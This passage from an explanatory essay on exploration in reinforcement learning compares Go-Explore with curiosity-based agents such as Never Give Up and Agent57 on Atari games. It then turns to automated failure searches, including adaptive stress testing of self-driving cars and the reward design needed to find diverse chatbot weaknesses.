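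If the agent stays among familiar states, it collects about 0.01 a step, for a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. If it walks down the old corridor, it collects the same 0.01 a step on the way and then the bonus for the new state, for a discounted total of about 1.13. An agent with accurate estimates of these totals would go back.

The agent might delay its return until it has finished the east maze, because a new state 20 steps away there is worth 0.82. *BeBold* (2020) describes a similar delay in an example with several corridors and a bonus of 1/N. An agent that switches corridors early stays away from the first one for a long time, because the bonuses there are lower than in the second. *BeBold* counts this as detachment, but an agent with accurate values would only be postponing its return.

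An agent abandons a frontier for good only if its value estimates are also inaccurate. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes detachment to a distant reward combined with catastrophic forgetting. Even slight forgetting can be enough. When the frontier is 200 steps away, going back is worth 13% more than staying. At 500 steps it is worth only 0.7% more, so a 1% error in the network's estimates could keep the agent from returning. With a discount factor of 0.999, the margin at that distance would be about 6%. Detachment should therefore be worst for agents that discount future rewards heavily and face long routes, and the routes in Montezuma's Revenge are very long.

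*On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) gives some evidence that forgetting holds agents back. A curious agent stopped improving in Montezuma's Revenge at 6,600 points, even with longer training or a larger network. A second agent, which started where the first had stalled and whose learning was kept separate, reached as many as 14,500 points. The paper concludes that the obstacle was interference between what the network learned about different parts of the game, not exploration. But the second agent began every attempt at the difficult point and never had to travel there. The experiment therefore removed derailment along with forgetting, so it can't show which one stopped the first agent.

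### Regrowing bonuses and larger memories

One possible fix is to let a state's bonus grow back while the agent is away. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) traces the idea to 1990, when Richard Sutton gave an agent called Dyna-Q+ a bonus that grew with the time since its last visit to a state. The agent would then be rewarded again for following the path to the western frontier. But it would also be rewarded for returning to the entrance of each maze and everywhere else it had already explored, and Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the fruitless cycle could repeat indefinitely.

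An experiment in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) suggests how much forgetting past visits can reduce a curious agent's reward. An agent in a small world of connected rooms received a bonus of 1/√N, where N was a visit count, and the program shrank every count by a fixed proportion at each iteration. Without shrinkage, the agent reached an average reward of 0.6 within ten million steps. It did worse when the counts shrank by 0.05% per iteration, and it earned almost nothing when they shrank by 0.1%.

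The paper presents the shrinkage as a model of forgetting, but it is equally a test of regrowing bonuses. At 0.1% per iteration, the count for an abandoned state halves in about 700 iterations. No count can rise above 1,000, so even the most familiar state always gives a bonus of at least 0.03, and the agent is still rewarded for visiting places it knows. The experiment used only one task, and slower regrowth might have done less harm. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) proposes a compromise in which the counts are reset at random, with a probability no higher than one minus the discount factor. For the agent in the corridor, that would be at most 1%.

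A *replay buffer* helps to counter the forgetting by storing past experience and continuing to train the network on it. To prevent detachment, it would have to hold the agent's experience of the west maze until the agent needed it again. Go-Explore's runs on Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge lasted 1.2 billion frames, or 300 million actions. A buffer of a million actions would hold only about the last 0.3% of such a run. Ecoffet and colleagues add that large buffers tend to make training unstable. Replay also doesn't prevent derailment, because the agent still takes random actions on its way back to the frontier.

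Another option is to store whole policies. In *PC-PG*, Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that uses its earlier policies to provide starting points for further learning. Learning about the east maze then need not erase the policy that crosses half of the west maze. The researchers proved that, for two idealised classes of environment, the experience the agent needs to find a near-optimal policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also report tests in which a standard curiosity bonus often failed to find the best policy.

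### Random actions on the way back

Even an agent that still has an accurate record of the frontier may fail to get there. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, curious agents rely on random actions to discover new states and on the bonus to return to them. The random actions that might find something new at the frontier also continue throughout the trip there and disturb the agent's route.

If 1% of an agent's actions are random and any random action ruins the route, the agent completes a 100-step route 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 500-step route only 0.7% of the time. On many real routes, the agent can recover from some random actions. If only one in ten does lasting harm, the agent completes the 500-step route 61% of the time. Derailment is therefore fairly mild where the agent can recover, but severe where a single random action is fatal.

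Using less randomness makes the return more reliable, but the agent needs some randomness when it arrives. Suppose it has to cover 500 steps without a random action and then take k random actions in a row to find anything new. If each action is random with probability ε, the chance of doing both is

(1 − ε)⁵⁰⁰ · εᵏ,

which is highest when ε = k/(500 + k). If one random action is enough, the best setting succeeds about once in 1,400 attempts. If the agent needs five, the best setting succeeds about once in 1.5 trillion. An agent that took no random actions on the way and only random actions at the frontier would succeed every time. The gap is smaller in practice, because a trained network still does something at the frontier when it isn't acting randomly, and that may be enough to reach a new state.

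*First return, then explore* explains why the usual refinements run into the same trade-off. Many programs *anneal* the randomness, starting with a lot and reducing it during training. The agent then can't complete a long, precise route until the randomness is low, and by then it has little randomness left for exploring beyond that route.

Other programs have the network learn a probability for each action. Ideally, it would strongly favor one action at each point on the familiar route and spread its probabilities more evenly in new places, but neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Programmers therefore add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the network for spreading its probabilities more evenly. The bonus applies along the whole route, so a large one derails the agent, while a small one leaves it exploring too little when it arrives.

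### Returning first, then exploring

Go-Explore separates the two parts of the trip. Its archive has one entry for each *cell*, a group of similar states. The entry holds a saved copy of the game at that point, the list of actions that led there from the start, the score along the way and the length of the list. The archive begins with only the starting state, and the program then repeats four steps:

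1. Pick a cell at random, favouring cells that have had little attention.
2. Return to it by restoring the saved game, with no exploration on the way.
3. Take random actions for up to 100 steps.
4. Add every new cell reached to the archive. If the cell is already there, replace its entry when the new route has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

In the two mazes, the western frontier would stay in the archive however long the program spent in the east, and the program would still return to it from time to time. The archive resembles the one in MAP-Elites, except that Go-Explore continues from the end of a stored route instead of mutating a policy and running it again from the start. This phase uses no neural network. The program explores by taking random actions, with a 95% chance at each step of repeating the previous action, so the player tends to keep moving in one direction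 for a while.

For its simplest cells, the program in the 2019 paper shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8 grey image with eight levels of brightness and treats all screens that give the same image as one cell. A second version uses domain knowledge. Its cells in Montezuma's Revenge combine the player's approximate position with the room, the level and the keys the player holds.

*First return, then explore* adjusts the size and brightness levels of the shrunken screens automatically. It tries out different settings on a sample of recent screens and gives each one the score

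H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1),

where n is the number of cells the setting produces, T is a target number, and H measures how evenly the screens are spread over the cells, from 0 to 1. A setting that produces twice the target number of cells loses about 30% of its score. A setting that puts nearly all the screens in one cell scores close to zero because H does.

For Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, the 2019 version gives each cell a weight of about

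1 + 0.1/√(times chosen + 0.001) + 0.3/√(times seen + 0.001),

and picks cells in proportion to their weights. A cell that the program has seen once and never chosen gets 4.5, while one it has seen 10,000 times and chosen 100 times gets 1.01. The later version drops most of this and uses 1/√(times seen + 1), which gives the same two cells 0.71 and 0.01. This is nearly the formula for the count bonus, but here it decides where the program starts exploring, so it never has to draw an agent along a used-up path.

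The 2019 version of Go-Explore can use domain knowledge to refine its choice of which cells to return to. It gives extra weight to cells with no recorded neighbour on one side, since they are probably at the frontier. It gives much more weight to a cell if the archive has no entry for the same place with more keys. It also divides a cell's weight by ten for each level the cell lies below the highest one reached.

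Restoring saved games greatly reduces the number of frames the search needs. Runs without domain knowledge that finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge took 640 million frames on average, and would have needed about 33 billion if the program had replayed every route from the start. Researchers dispute whether it is fair to compare a program that restores saved games with agents that have to walk back, and a later version of Go-Explore uses a learned policy to return to earlier states instead.

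Researchers are still building on this loop. *TopoExplore* (2026) adds a rule that favours choosing cells around the rim of a hole in the explored region until the program has tried each one a set number of times. *Twin* (2026) uses a Go-Explore-style search to look for possible goals in games whose rules the player hasn't been told.

### Turning a lucky run into a reliable player

The exploration phase produces a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves exactly as it did before, but the tests change that behavior in two ways. The player has to do nothing for up to 30 steps at the start, which changes the timing of every hazard. The game also sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the player chose, with a probability of 25% in *First return, then explore*.

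To produce a player that can cope with this, Ecoffet and colleagues used the *backward algorithm* of Tim Salimans and Richard Chen. It starts a neural network near the end of the recorded run and trains it from there by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the disturbances switched on. Once the network scores at least as well as the recording from that point, the algorithm moves the starting point slightly earlier and resumes training, repeating this until the network can play from the beginning. Each stage adds only a short stretch of unfamiliar play because the network has already learned to play the later part.

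The network earns the game's own reward but none for copying the recording, so it can skip the recording's detours and sometimes outscores the run it learned from. Training succeeded in 40% of attempts with one recording and in all five attempts with ten recordings from different searches.

Some lucky runs can't be made reliable. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a bridge some distance away. In a simulator where the traffic is identical every time, Go-Explore will eventually find a sequence of steps that dodges every car. Because that route is shorter than the one over the bridge, it replaces the bridge route in the archive, although no policy could follow it safely in real traffic. They call this a new form of deception. The archive keeps the better-scoring route to each cell, and the score doesn't reflect how much a route depends on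 luck. It would help to keep more of the recorded routes, or to return to cells using a policy that has to deal with changing traffic.

### What it scored on Atari games

The 2019 results were far above anything that curious agents had achieved:

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier curious agents | about 11,500 | 0 |
| Go-Explore without domain knowledge | 43,763 | no reward found |
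| Go-Explore with domain knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Human expert | 34,900 | 47,821 |

The comparison somewhat favours Go-Explore, because most earlier agents faced random disturbances throughout training, while Go-Explore faced them only in its second phase, after exploring without them. Even so, a fourfold improvement achieved with purely random exploration is strong evidence that returning to stored places helps.

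The best single run with domain knowledge scored more than 18 million points, compared with a human record of about 1.2 million. The network had trained on recordings that ended with level 3, but the later levels are nearly identical to that one, so the network finished 1,441 of them.

The table also shows how much the results depend on how cells are defined. In Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge raised the score fifteenfold, although it also changed how the program chose cells and which recordings it trained on. In Pitfall, the program that used shrunken screens as cells found 22 rooms and then almost stopped discovering new cells, probably because many different places in the game look alike. A search can't return to a frontier if its archive treats it as a place already found. When the cells included the room number, the program found all 255 rooms.

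Go-Explore also found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge. A certain sequence of actions keeps the player in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Of 100 searches without domain knowledge, 57 finished the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed such routes before training the network. They suggest using the algorithm to find bugs in games and simulators before release.

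The later paper appeared in *Nature* in 2021 and covers eleven games that were notoriously hard to explore or in which earlier algorithms still scored below the average human. These are the preprint's figures for trained networks, using shrunken screens and no domain knowledge:

| Game | Best earlier algorithm | Average human | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 1,383 | 2,630 | 197,376 |
| Bowling | 69 | 160 | 260 |
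| Centipede | 10,166 | 12,017 | 1,422,628 |
| Freeway | 34 | 30 | 34 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,351 | 7,588 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 69,571 | 95,756 |
| Skiing | −10,386 | −4,336 | −3,660 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 12,326 | 19,671 |
| Venture | 1,916 | 1,187 | 2,281 |

Go-Explore beat the average human in every game and the best earlier algorithm in all but Freeway, where both algorithms reached the maximum score. Nature Asia's press release for the published paper reports a fourfold improvement in Montezuma's Revenge and a score above the human average in Pitfall. The 2019 version had found no reward in Pitfall without domain knowledge, and the automatic adjustment of the cells is probably the main reason for the improvement. The preprint reports that, with domain knowledge, Go-Explore scored 1,731,645 points in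 Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 in Pitfall, where the maximum is 112,000.

The paper also reports running the exploration phase alone on 55 Atari games. According to NVIDIA, the published version reports that this phase beat the best earlier algorithms in 85.5% of them, up from 83.6% in the preprint. This figure is less informative than the table because it compares the best recorded run in a game without random disturbances with the scores of agents that had to play reliably.

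These scores don't separate the effects of detachment and derailment, because Go-Explore removes both at once. Bootstrapped DQN, an earlier method that Ecoffet and colleagues discuss, comes closer to separating them. It trains several networks and follows one of them for a whole episode. The networks tend to agree about familiar places and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so the agent can travel fairly directly to a little-known area and then explore. But it has no archive, and it scored only 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues suspect detachment, but the low score is weak evidence because the method differs from Go-Explore in many other ways. A simulated robot-arm task gives more direct evidence of derailment. A curious agent using the same cells as Go-Explore found ways to grasp an object but rarely managed to repeat them.

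## The rival view that better curiosity rewards are enough

Most of the curious agents that Go-Explore beat used a lifelong bonus, which falls each time the agent visits a state and never recovers. Detachment might be a fault of that bonus, and a better one might fix it without an archive of saved games. A team at DeepMind tried this in 2020.

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, accept part of Go-Explore's diagnosis but disagree about the remedy. They agree that once a state has lost its novelty, an agent has no incentive to return to it, whatever lies beyond.

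### A bonus that returns with every episode

Their agent, also called Never Give Up, keeps a memory of the states it has visited in the current episode and empties it when the episode ends. In simplified form, the nth visit to a state within an episode gives a reward of 1/√n. Instead of an exact count, the agent uses the total similarity between the current state and its nearest neighbours in the memory.

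The program then multiplies this payment by a lifelong factor α, which is high in places the agent has rarely seen in any episode:

bonus = per-episode bonus · min(max(α, 1), 5).

The factor can multiply the bonus by up to five but can't reduce it below the per-episode amount. A state the agent has visited thousands of times still gives the full per-episode bonus on the first visit in each new episode.

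In the two imaginary mazes, this gives the agent a reason to walk back to the western frontier. Suppose the path there has 200 states and the agent has walked it 10,000 times. A lifelong count bonus would give 0.01 per step, or 2 for the whole path, whereas the per-episode bonus gives 200. An agent that circles among ten states near the start for 200 steps receives only about 76, because the bonus for a state shrinks with each repeat visit. New states beyond the frontier give up to 5 each.

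Because the old path keeps giving reward, the agent should keep walking it, and this practice should reduce forgetting. But an equally large east maze that the agent has fully explored would give just as much reward for its first 200 steps. The agent could keep returning to the east maze and forget the west one anyway.

A bonus that never fades also distracts the agent from the game's own score. Never Give Up therefore trains one network to follow 32 policies that weigh the bonus differently, and the researchers test the policy that gives it no weight. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added a program that learns which of the 32 policies to run at each stage of training, and separate networks to predict the bonus and the game's reward. Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the average human in all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

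Agent57 also partly addresses derailment. It plays 256 copies of the game at once, each with a different rate of random actions, from 40% down to about 0.03%. If a route takes 500 steps and any random action ruins it, an agent with a 1% rate almost never completes it. At its lowest rate, Agent57 succeeds 88% of the time. It can still explore at the end of the route, because the bonus leads it to new states without random actions.

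### How the two bonuses scored

The DeepMind researchers tested each bonus separately, which makes their results more informative than a single high score. The scores in the first three columns are averages of three runs of 35 billion frames, while Agent57's are averages of six runs of about 100 billion frames.

| Game | Lifelong bonus only | Per-episode bonus only | Never Give Up | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
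| Gravitar | 15,600 | 12,400 | 14,100 | 19,214 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 10,400 | 3,000 | 10,400 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall | −0.5 | 15,200 | 8,400 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 19,500 | 40,600 | 100,000 | 79,716 |
| Solaris | 4,300 | 5,700 | 4,900 | 44,200 |
| Venture | 2,700 | 46 | 1,700 | 2,624 |

Pitfall is the best case for the rival view. An agent with only the per-episode bonus averaged 15,200 points there, while one with only the lifelong bonus found no reward. Never Give Up explored 46 rooms in an average episode and crossed 14 of them before its first reward. The results varied a lot between runs, with a spread of about 9,800 points around Agent57's average.

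In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, adding a bonus that doesn't fade didn't help. Never Give Up scored no more than the lifelong bonus alone, which suggests that fading bonuses weren't the main obstacle. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain that to score above about 16,000, a player has to reach the second level through a long series of moves that earn no immediate reward, and the network has trouble connecting those moves with the reward that eventually follows. The policy with the strongest bonus outscored the one that pursued only points, so the agent could reach places that its score-seeking policy never learned to use.

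The bonuses also differ in how they recognise a familiar state, so the Pitfall result isn't purely an effect of resetting the memory. The lifelong bonus uses the whole screen, while the per-episode bonus uses a summary of it from a network trained to predict which action led from one screen to the next. This summary tends to keep what the agent controls and drop the rest.

A smaller experiment shows how much the summary matters. The researchers built mazes whose walls changed colour at every step. With the learned summary, the agent followed each branch as far as it could and then backtracked, often for dozens of steps. With an untrained summary and the same per-episode bonus, it learned to avoid the walls but could collect its bonus by moving back and forth between two squares, because the changing colours always looked new. A bonus that returns every episode therefore also needs a good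 rule for what counts as the same state, as novelty search and Go-Explore do.

None of these scores shows whether an agent lost track of a frontier it had once reached. To test this directly, researchers could record rarely visited states during training, then run later versions of the network from the start of the game and from halfway along the old route. A network that could finish the route from halfway but never set out from the start would have lost the incentive, while one that also failed from halfway would probably have forgotten the way.

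### A guarantee for agents that keep a map

Older methods show that rewarding novelty need not cause detachment. R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, keeps a table of every state and action. Until the agent has tried an action in a state a set number of times, R-MAX assumes that the action leads to the highest possible reward. After that, it uses the recorded outcomes. The agent plans with the whole table before it acts, so it heads for untried actions whenever the expected reward justifies the steps needed to reach them.

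Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, such an agent achieves near-optimal reward in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. In the two mazes, the untried actions at the western frontier would keep their high assumed value however long the agent spent in the east. The table would still contain the path to them, and the agent would take no random actions along the way. It might ignore a very distant frontier, but only if even the highest possible reward there would add almost nothing to its total.

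The guarantee supports the view that novelty rewards are not inherently the problem. But R-MAX's table also serves the same purpose as Go-Explore's archive, since it records where the frontier is and how to get there. No program could fill in such a table for a video game, which has far too many possible screens. Never Give Up restores the incentive to return to the frontier, but it still relies on a neural network to store how to get there.

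### Saved games, predictable games and hand-made cells

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind also doubted that Go-Explore had solved the same problem as their agents. They listed its 2019 version among methods that "side-step the exploration problem" with hand-made features, domain knowledge or privileged training. Go-Explore loaded saved games, explored in predictable versions of the games and used hand-made cells for its highest scores. These advantages could all help to explain its success without any theory of detachment.

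Ecoffet and colleagues reply in *First return, then explore* that Agent57's games were too predictable. The only randomness was a wait of up to 30 steps at the start, so an agent could do well by memorising moves for about 30 starting positions. Go-Explore's networks also had to cope with randomly repeated actions (*sticky actions*). Without domain knowledge, they still outscored Agent57 in seven of eleven games, including Montezuma's Revenge. Agent57 did better in Gravitar, Pitfall, Solaris and Venture.

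Some differences made Go-Explore's task harder, but others favored it. Its episodes could last 400,000 frames, or nearly two hours of play, while Agent57's stopped after 30 minutes. Go-Explore also used only 30 billion frames for most games, but that figure excludes the frames it skipped by restoring saved games. Ecoffet and colleagues consider this exclusion fair because most practical training takes place in simulators that can save and restore their state.

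Later curious agents need far less experience than Agent57 did. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored 614 in the game Berzerk after a billion frames, whereas a later agent called MEME scored 38,838.

### Returning without saved games

The best reply to the objection about saved games is *policy-based Go-Explore*, which has to play its way back to each cell. Its network receives a goal along with the current screen and learns to reach that goal. Each trip has four parts:

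1. The program picks a cell from the archive and looks up the best recorded route to it, as a list of cells.
2. It gives the network the next cell on the list as a goal. The network earns a reward of 1 for each goal it reaches and 3 for the last one, and it may skip up to nine cells ahead.
3. If the network takes too long to reach the next cell, the program makes its actions gradually more random until it gets there.
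4. On arrival, the program chooses with equal probability between random actions and new goals for the network, such as a neighbouring cell that isn't in the archive.

With sticky actions throughout training, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall. The first score is more than ten times Agent57's, and the second is slightly above Agent57's. So Go-Explore can beat the curiosity-based agents without restoring saved games or exploring a perfectly predictable game. But this version used the domain-knowledge cells, and Ecoffet and colleagues didn't report one that used shrunken screens, so the objection about hand-made cells still applies.

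Another team independently developed a similar agent, DTSIL, which also follows recorded routes with a learned policy and uses hand-made cells. After 3.2 billion frames, policy-based Go-Explore was ahead by roughly 18,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 in Pitfall, although DTSIL played without sticky actions. Because two teams got the approach to work, its ability to return without saved games is less likely to depend on some detail of Go-Explore's code.

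Restoring saved games still seems to help a great deal. With domain-knowledge cells, the version that restores them scored about 18 times as much as the policy-based version in Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much in Pitfall. These ratios probably overstate the benefit, because the policy-based version's scores were still rising when training stopped. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy-based version also had to end each episode at the player's first death to avoid a bug in the software that runs the game.

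The policy-based version also departs from the rule of returning first and exploring afterwards, because its network discovers cells on the way to its target. It found about twice as many cells this way as random actions found after arrival, so exploring on the way can be useful if the agent still reaches its destination most of the time. After arrival, pursuing new goals uncovered about four times as many cells as random actions did.

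### Routes that depend on luck

Restoring saved games also affects which routes a search finds. Suppose the busy highway in the robot example has six lanes, and one random attempt in ten gets the robot across each lane. A program that saves its progress after every lane needs about 60 attempts to cross. A robot that starts again from the roadside each time gets across once in a million attempts. Restoring saved games makes the crossing look easy, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive.

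Policy-based Go-Explore would be much less likely to make this mistake, because it would face different traffic on every trip and would rarely get far. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest recording how often the policy reaches each cell. The program could then keep the bridge route until the policy could reliably follow the shorter one. Another suggestion is to run the search with saved games many times under different conditions and keep the routes that recur. They tested neither idea, because lucky routes hadn't been a major obstacle in their experiments.

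Two of the Atari games may show a mild form of the problem. In Gravitar, the exploration phase found runs that averaged 13,385 points, but the networks trained on such runs averaged only 7,588. In Venture, the score fell from 3,074 to 2,281. The recorded runs may have depended on luck that a network couldn't reproduce, or the training may have worked less well in these games. In most of the eleven games, the trained networks matched or beat the recorded runs.

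### A robot arm that could not repeat its grasp

The most direct evidence of derailment comes from a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two behind latched doors, and was rewarded only when the object reached the right shelf. The program controlled all nine joints independently. Using saved simulator states, Go-Explore found a successful sequence for every shelf in all of its 20-million-frame runs.

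Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore with a curious agent that received a count bonus of 1/√n for the same cells. The curious agent found no reward in any of 40 runs, each two billion frames long. Even after a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used, it had discovered only a fraction of the cells Go-Explore found.

To find out where it got stuck, they examined 20 of these runs and counted visits to cells in which one side of the gripper touched the object and to cells in which both sides did, which they called a grasp. Every run discovered both kinds of cell, but 18 visited grasp cells at least ten times less often than one-sided touch cells. Of the other two, one never lifted the object, and the other lifted it at least ten times less often than it grasped it.

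A lack of incentive can't easily explain this. Grasping had a count ten times lower than touching, so its bonus was about three times higher. The agent had found a valuable stepping stone but repeatedly failed to return to it, as the derailment account predicts.

But the counts don't show that random actions caused the failure. Grasping is hard to learn, and the agent may have had too few successes to learn from, however steadily it moved. Running the same agent at several levels of randomness would help separate these explanations. With a version of the same learning algorithm, 198 of 200 networks trained on Go-Explore's recorded runs did learn to put the object on the shelf reliably. But because they were trained with the backward algorithm, those networks didn't have to rediscover the grasp from scratch.

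Go-Explore's success on this task is also weaker evidence about derailment than it looks, because it can restore a saved grasp instead of having to learn one during exploration. Policy-based Go-Explore would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers tested it only on the two Atari games. The curious agent had only a lifelong bonus, so the experiment doesn't show how Never Give Up's combined bonus would have done.

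### Switching off exploration after arrival

Zhao Yang and colleagues at Leiden University tested the value of exploring after a return by switching that step on and off in a single algorithm. Comparisons between whole agents can't isolate this value, because the agents differ in so many other ways. The Leiden agent picks a state it has seen before and tries to reach it with a learned policy. In one version the episode ends on arrival, and in the other the agent then takes a number of random actions.

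*When to Go, and When to Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) tested exploring after arrival in three small grid worlds, two of which contained lava. It measured how well the agent could reach every possible state and counted the extra random steps against the agent's budget. Exploring after arrival improved the results in all three worlds. After 200,000 steps in a world of four rooms, the agent that stopped on arrival had barely entered the last room, while the one that kept exploring had covered three rooms thoroughly and was moving into the fourth.

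The same experiments provide some evidence against derailment. The researchers varied the share of random actions on the way to the goal and found that performance in the four-room world fell only when every action was random. They report similar results in the worlds with lava. But routes in such small worlds are short, and derailment should matter most on long routes with little room for error, such as those in Montezuma's Revenge.

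They also tried exploring less often from familiar states. After n visits to a goal, the agent explored from it with probability (1/n)^β. A β of 0.05, which still gives a 79% chance after 100 visits, did slightly better than always exploring. A β of 1 cuts that chance to 1%, and it did clearly worse.

*First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to two simulated control tasks, moving a robot arm to a target and steering through a U-shaped maze. Exploring after arrival helped there too, but only in the middle of training. At first the agent couldn't reach its goals, so it never got to explore from them. By the end, the agents with and without this extra exploration had both discovered everything. Yang and colleagues expect a more lasting benefit in environments with many bottlenecks, where an agent that stops on arrival might never see the whole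 space.

These results are good evidence that an agent sent to a known state should keep exploring when it gets there. They are less relevant to the dispute with Never Give Up, because an agent that follows a curiosity bonus has no reason to stop when it reaches a frontier. Both Leiden agents also chose their goals from a stored record of visited states, so the experiments didn't test what happens without such a record.

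## Whether the search for AI failures is misled or succeeds too easily

The score of a failure search is harder to interpret than an agent's score in Montezuma's Revenge, where a low score means the agent explored badly. A failure search can go wrong whether its score is near zero or almost perfect.

People often confuse three different problems. A *deceptive* score leads the search away from failures. A *flat* score is the same for every attempt until one produces a failure. In exploitation collapse, the search can get a high score by finding only a few easy failures.

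A deceptive score calls for a reward for novelty or an archive of low-scoring attempts. With a flat score, the search needs help only until it finds a first failure. That help could be a measure of near misses, an easier target to practise on, or a more systematic way of exploring. Exploitation collapse calls for a new score that rewards repeats less. Better exploration alone won't fix it, because an attacker that already succeeds 90% of the time has little to gain from trying anything else.

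### Two weaknesses in one chatbot

Suppose a chatbot has two weaknesses. Attacks of kind A work 60% of the time and attacks of kind B work 5% of the time. On average, 1,000 attempts would find:

| Attempts at A | Attempts at B | Failures of kind A | Failures of kind B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 910 | 90 | 546 | 4.5 | 550.5 |
| 500 | 500 | 300 | 25 | 325 |

A program that maximises successes will end up using only A. This is what its designers asked for, and a better optimiser would do the same. The designers' mistake was to count successes instead of kinds of success. Trying B 90 times would have given a 99% chance of at least one success with it, and would have reduced the total only from 600 successes to about 550.

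One remedy is to give a smaller reward for each repeat of the same kind of failure. Suppose the reward for the nth failure of a kind is 1/n. After m attempts at a kind with success rate p, the program has found about pm failures of that kind, so the expected reward for the next attempt is about p · 1/(pm) = 1/m. Because the success rate cancels out, the program maximizes its total reward by splitting its attempts evenly. If the reward is 1/√n instead, like the count bonus in reinforcement learning, the expected reward for the next attempt is about √(p/m), and the program maximizes its total by making 12 times as many attempts at A as at B. That is roughly 923 attempts at A and 77 at B, which would find about 554 failures of kind A and 4 of kind B.

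Both rules need a program that can tell A from B. Choosing what counts as a different kind of failure is the same problem as choosing a behaviour descriptor.

### Crashes that need unlikely events

*Adaptive stress testing*, a method for finding faults in aircraft systems and self-driving cars, uses a score that can be both flat and deceptive. An adversary controls the surroundings in a simulator and searches for the most likely series of events that ends in a failure. The adversary loses points for unlikely events because engineers learn more from a crash that could happen under ordinary conditions than from one that requires several rare coincidences.

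A well-designed car crashes only when something unlikely happens. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that an adversary rewarded for likely events may learn to produce only those and never find a crash.

The adversary receives 0 for a crash and loses 100,000 points if the run ends without one. At every other step, it loses points according to how far its action is from the average action, measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each part of the action normally varies.

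Any crash therefore scores higher than any run without one, but an adversary that has never caused a crash has never received that higher score. Suppose one run loses 50 points for ordinary events, and another loses 200 for stranger events and nearly ends in a crash. With the 100,000-point penalty for not crashing, their totals are −100,050 and −100,200, so the near miss scores worse.

In the experiment, a simulated car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian tries to cross. At each step the adversary chooses six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration, the error in the car's reading of the pedestrian's position, and the error in its reading of the pedestrian's velocity, each in two directions. Koren and Kochenderfer set up three scenarios and tried three search methods on each:

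| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's starting distance from the middle of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Number of steps | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Length of each step | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.05 s |
| Extra penalty for ending far from the pedestrian | Yes | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Found crashes | Found none | Found none |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Found crashes | Found crashes | Found none |
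| Go-Explore | Found crashes | Found crashes | Found crashes |

In the easy scenario, average events lead to a collision, so the best possible total is 0. The extra penalty there helps guide the search because it shrinks as the car and pedestrian end up closer together. The paper gives the penalty as 1,000 times the distance in one place and 10,000 times in another. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible action sequences and favours branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. Each method ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500.

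Koren and Kochenderfer needed a new definition of a cell for Go-Explore because they treated the simulator as a black box, so the program had no access to the positions of the car and the pedestrian. They defined a cell by the step number and a rounded version of the latest action, and the program returned to a cell by replaying the actions that had led there. It favoured cells that had led to high scores and cells it had rarely visited or chosen.

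These cells are crude, because two runs share a cell if their latest actions are similar, even if the pedestrian is halfway across the road in one and still at the kerb in the other. They still worked, which suggests that continuing from stored runs can help even when the cells describe the situation badly.

Go-Explore was better at finding crashes than at finding likely ones. In the easy scenario, reinforcement learning found the most likely crashes and Go-Explore found the least likely. In the medium scenario, tree search did better than Go-Explore. Koren and Kochenderfer also applied the backward algorithm from Go-Explore's second phase to each method's crashes, and it made them more likely in every case.

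The medium and hard scenarios differ only in step length, so comparing them isolates its effect. Shorter steps mean more decisions and make random accelerations cancel out more. If the adversary picks accelerations independently at each step, halving the step length reduces the typical change in the pedestrian's velocity over five seconds by about 29%.

Reinforcement learning's failure in the medium scenario is harder to explain. The pedestrian started further away and the hint disappeared, so either change could be responsible. The penalty for unlikely events applied in all three scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether the score was flat or deceptive. Rerunning the medium scenario without that penalty would help to tell which. Koren and Kochenderfer also report no repeated runs, which matters for methods that depend on chance.

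### Twenty-five versions of one accident

Once stress testing starts finding failures, it can also keep finding the same kind. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk and used tree search to collect 25 failures. In all 25, the front car stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then came too close to it.

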